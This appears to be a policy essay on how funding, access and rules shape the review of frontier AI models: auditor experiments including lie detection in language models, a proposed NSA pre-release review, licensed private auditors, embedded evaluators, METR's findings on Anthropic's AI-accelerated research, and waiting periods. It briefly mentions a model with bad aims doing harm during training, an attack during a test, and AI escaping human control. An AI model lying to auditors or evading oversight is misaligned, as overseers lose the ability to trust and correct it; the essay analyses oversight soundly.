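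Goyal and colleagues also tested how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive, however, in catching a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

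They also tested lie detection on four language models. Seeing one layer inside the model helped a lot, but seeing more layers added little and did not always help with new kinds of lie. The auditors were tiny and none of the models was at the frontier, so the results can't be used to decide how much a government should spend. But they suggest that money can make up for poor access in some audits, and that it is a bad substitute for access when the evaluator suspects the evidence is fake.

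### When the reviewer misses its deadline

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain powerful models before releasing them, and to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

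The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but a default approval provision would let it go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. The bill is still in committee.

Default approval changes what a shortage of reviewers does. Suppose developers submit 24 models a year, evenly spaced, and a full review takes one team a month:

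| | One team | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate: wait for a model submitted after a year | 13 months, and rising | 1 month |
| Default approval after 60 days: longest wait | 60 days | 1 month |
| Default approval after 60 days: models fully reviewed | Half | All |

With a strict gate, one team falls 12 models further behind in each of the first two years, so adding a second team saves each developer a year or more. With default approval, a second team saves at most a month but doubles the number of models examined. An underfunded reviewer therefore causes long delays under a strict gate, while under default approval it causes only short delays but leaves many models unexamined.

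Sixty days is short only compared with the wait in a growing backlog. Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon in its app within 49 days of announcing it. If a model waited the full 60 days and then went on sale unexamined, its developer would bear most of the burden of a review and nobody would get the benefit.

Extra funding could even lengthen some delays under this bill, because the deadline limits the review but not the repairs. Suppose a well-staffed NSA finds a fault on day 25 and the developer needs six weeks to fix it. The model comes out on day 67. If the agency had been too busy to look, the developer could have released the faulty model on day 30, or on day 60 with the extension.

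A deadline can also distort the decisions an agency makes just before it. The FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and those drugs later had more safety problems than others. An NSA team that was running late might issue a long list of cautious recommendations on day 59, since a developer would generally have to follow them and the agency would avoid an embarrassing default. Developers might be slow to hand over documents if the clock started when they submitted the model. Starting it only once the file was complete would prevent that, but the agency could then stop the clock by asking for more documents.

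The caseload under the bill could be much larger than the number of new models, because developers would also have to submit models after "substantial modifications". If each of the 24 models had two such updates a year, the NSA would receive 72 cases and need six teams instead of two. The Commerce Department's definition of "substantial" could affect waiting times more than a large budget increase.

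Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. That may be right about weapons of mass destruction, where the test itself can be secret. But excluding them also means a shortage at one agency affects every covered model.

Anthropic had pitched a narrower design to Congress. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Tech Trenches. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would not routinely hold up releases, so funding for evaluators would barely affect ordinary release dates. The funding could affect whether the government had convincing evidence in court, since a department without its own test results would struggle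 to prove an imminent danger.

### Private auditors with a state licence

Some American states are trying to expand review capacity without a large public agency. According to the policy writer Leicht, California recently joined the few that use "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI developers. LawAI expects developers to pay for the checks under such schemes, in which case the auditors' income would grow with their caseload. In a normal market, a long queue would attract new firms.

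There are currently few firms to attract. Leicht considers METR the closest to an organisation that can do the whole job, with Apollo Research not far behind. The others do narrower work. A state can license a dozen firms quickly, but they would have to hire from the same small group of experts as METR, AISI and the developers. For the first few years, fees might mostly raise salaries, and public evaluators that can't match them would lose staff.

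The effect on pace depends heavily on whether auditors have to approve companies or individual models. If six developers each need one company-wide audit a year, auditors have six large jobs and no model has to wait for them. If every model needs a certificate before release, auditors have about 50 jobs a year at the autumn's release rate, and two or three qualified firms could delay releases across the industry.

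Audits of the company could still affect pace indirectly, by making the developer spend more on safeguards, but only if someone acts on a bad result. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports the idea of independently audited risk reports but warns that a developer could write one that meets the requirements and reveals little. He notes that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its own policy.

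Public money might therefore do most good by funding repeat tests of AI audits, since developers won't pay for them. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them a fixed fee and repeated some of their measurements. Repeat tests would make AI audits stricter, and probably slower.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI made the same commitment.

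An evaluator who is already inside can do much of the review during development instead of waiting for the finished model. A fault caught halfway through training may also be cheaper to fix, as the Pentagon's testers found with faults caught early in weapons development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for starting early on safety grounds. He thinks release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, which supports his argument.

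More funding would let evaluators watch more companies and more of each company's work, but it would not give them any power over those companies. In Leicht's plan, embedded evaluators would report to the government, and officials would decide what to do. At first, officials might just phone the developer, but even a single call could delay a model for months, however quickly the evaluators worked. Leicht accepts that evaluators who get on well with a company's staff may become less willing to criticise it, and suggests rotating them.

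Access is again the main limit. According to thezvi, developers give evaluators some access, but less than an employee would have, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of what deep access can produce. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it. But the researchers had access that outsiders rarely get.

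They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any increase came from using AI in its own research. METR (2026) had already tried to answer a related question from outside the company in July. It took Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and worked out what this implied for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the gain in research must be smaller. Under standard economic assumptions, each researcher's output had still more than doubled. This calculation assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it.

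Anthropic's own evidence had also been weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size and how it framed its questions.

For the autumn project, METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. They also held about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length. METR published its findings on 5 November:

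- Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considered this number very uncertain.
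- AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than doing research alone.

METR's estimate is much more careful than the staff's own. In informal polls, employees with the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. But METR's estimate has problems too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could also understate progress if AI is taking over more of the research.

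Outsiders can't check much of METR's report of about 100 pages, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts partly on safety grounds, saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company also had a commercial reason to keep them secret. But his concern about pace is reasonable, because an evaluator who moves between developers, or publishes in detail, could speed up the slower ones by spreading the leader's methods.

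If METR is right, a 30-day hold on all of Anthropic's research would now prevent as much progress as a 60-day hold would have at the old rate. Evaluators also have less time. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Two of those training runs ended around the time of METR's 11-week investigation, so the investigation lasted about as long as Anthropic took to produce two new models.

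The work also took up some of Anthropic's research time. Two of its leading specialists in measuring this speed-up met METR's researchers frequently, gathered data and commented on the analysis. That is little time for a company of Anthropic's size, but it would be more if several evaluators each wanted the same two people.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Review before release hardly affects a developer's internal research, but a waiting period on using new models for that research would slow it directly. In his November essay, Amodei listed speed limits on AI that improves AI among five principles for a law. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment and exempts safety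 work. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

The simplest way to estimate the effect is to assume that each model takes 120 days to build, that the developer needs the previous model to build it, and that all work on the next model stops during the wait. A 60-day wait then turns a 120-day cycle into a 180-day one. That assumption is too strong. Researchers can keep working with the older model, prepare data and plan experiments. If they work at 80% of the speed they would reach with the newest model, a 60-day wait loses only 12 days:

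| Wait | Cycle if work stops | Models a year | Cycle if work continues at 80% speed | Models a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 | 120 days | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 2.7 | 123 days | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 2.0 | 132 days | 2.8 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 1.7 | 138 days | 2.6 |

The 80% is an assumption, but METR's findings give a rough lower limit. If Anthropic is working at twice its old pace and four-fifths of the increase comes from AI, losing all of that help would reduce it to about 1.2 times the old pace, or 60% of its present speed. A waiting period would remove only the newest model, so it should slow the company less. Even at 60% speed, a 60-day wait would reduce the number of models from 3.0 to about 2.5 a year. A developer that trains several models in parallel, as Anthropic seems to, might be slowed even less, because another model may be near the end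 of its waiting period.

The effect would grow if AI took over more of the research. At the extreme, a model could design and train its successor in a few days with almost no human help. The waiting period would then take up nearly the whole cycle. A 14-day wait would limit a developer to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits these numbers, because the rule would have little effect at today's speeds and a large effect if development suddenly became much faster.

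Critics who want AI development to stop think the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations will take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He calls this estimate generous because it assumes no progress during the waits.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. The longer version might also add less time than that. Six waits of 90 days add up to 540 days, about a year and a half, but they delay the last model by that much only if all other work stops. If researchers carry on at 80% speed during the waits, the delay is just 108 days.

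Others think the proposal goes too far. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could stop it. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford will protect those companies from competition. Tech Trenches similarly objects to the cost of government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait. The law would apply only at or near the frontier, so it would not cover most small companies. But a challenger that got close would face the full cost with much less income than Anthropic.

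Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it observes the 14-day wait. The company decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt, and it has announced no public record of which projects use a new model. An embedded evaluator could inspect such a record, so funding evaluators would make the wait more likely to happen. The evaluator would also need a rule about when the wait starts, or a developer could use a nearly finished model while it was still officially in training.

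More funding for reviewers does not change the length of a fixed waiting period, but it lets evaluators learn more about the model in that time. Amodei's proposal, however, would also let an agency extend the wait. If the agency extended it until its tests were complete, internal research would have to wait for those tests, and a shortage of testers could prolong the delay.
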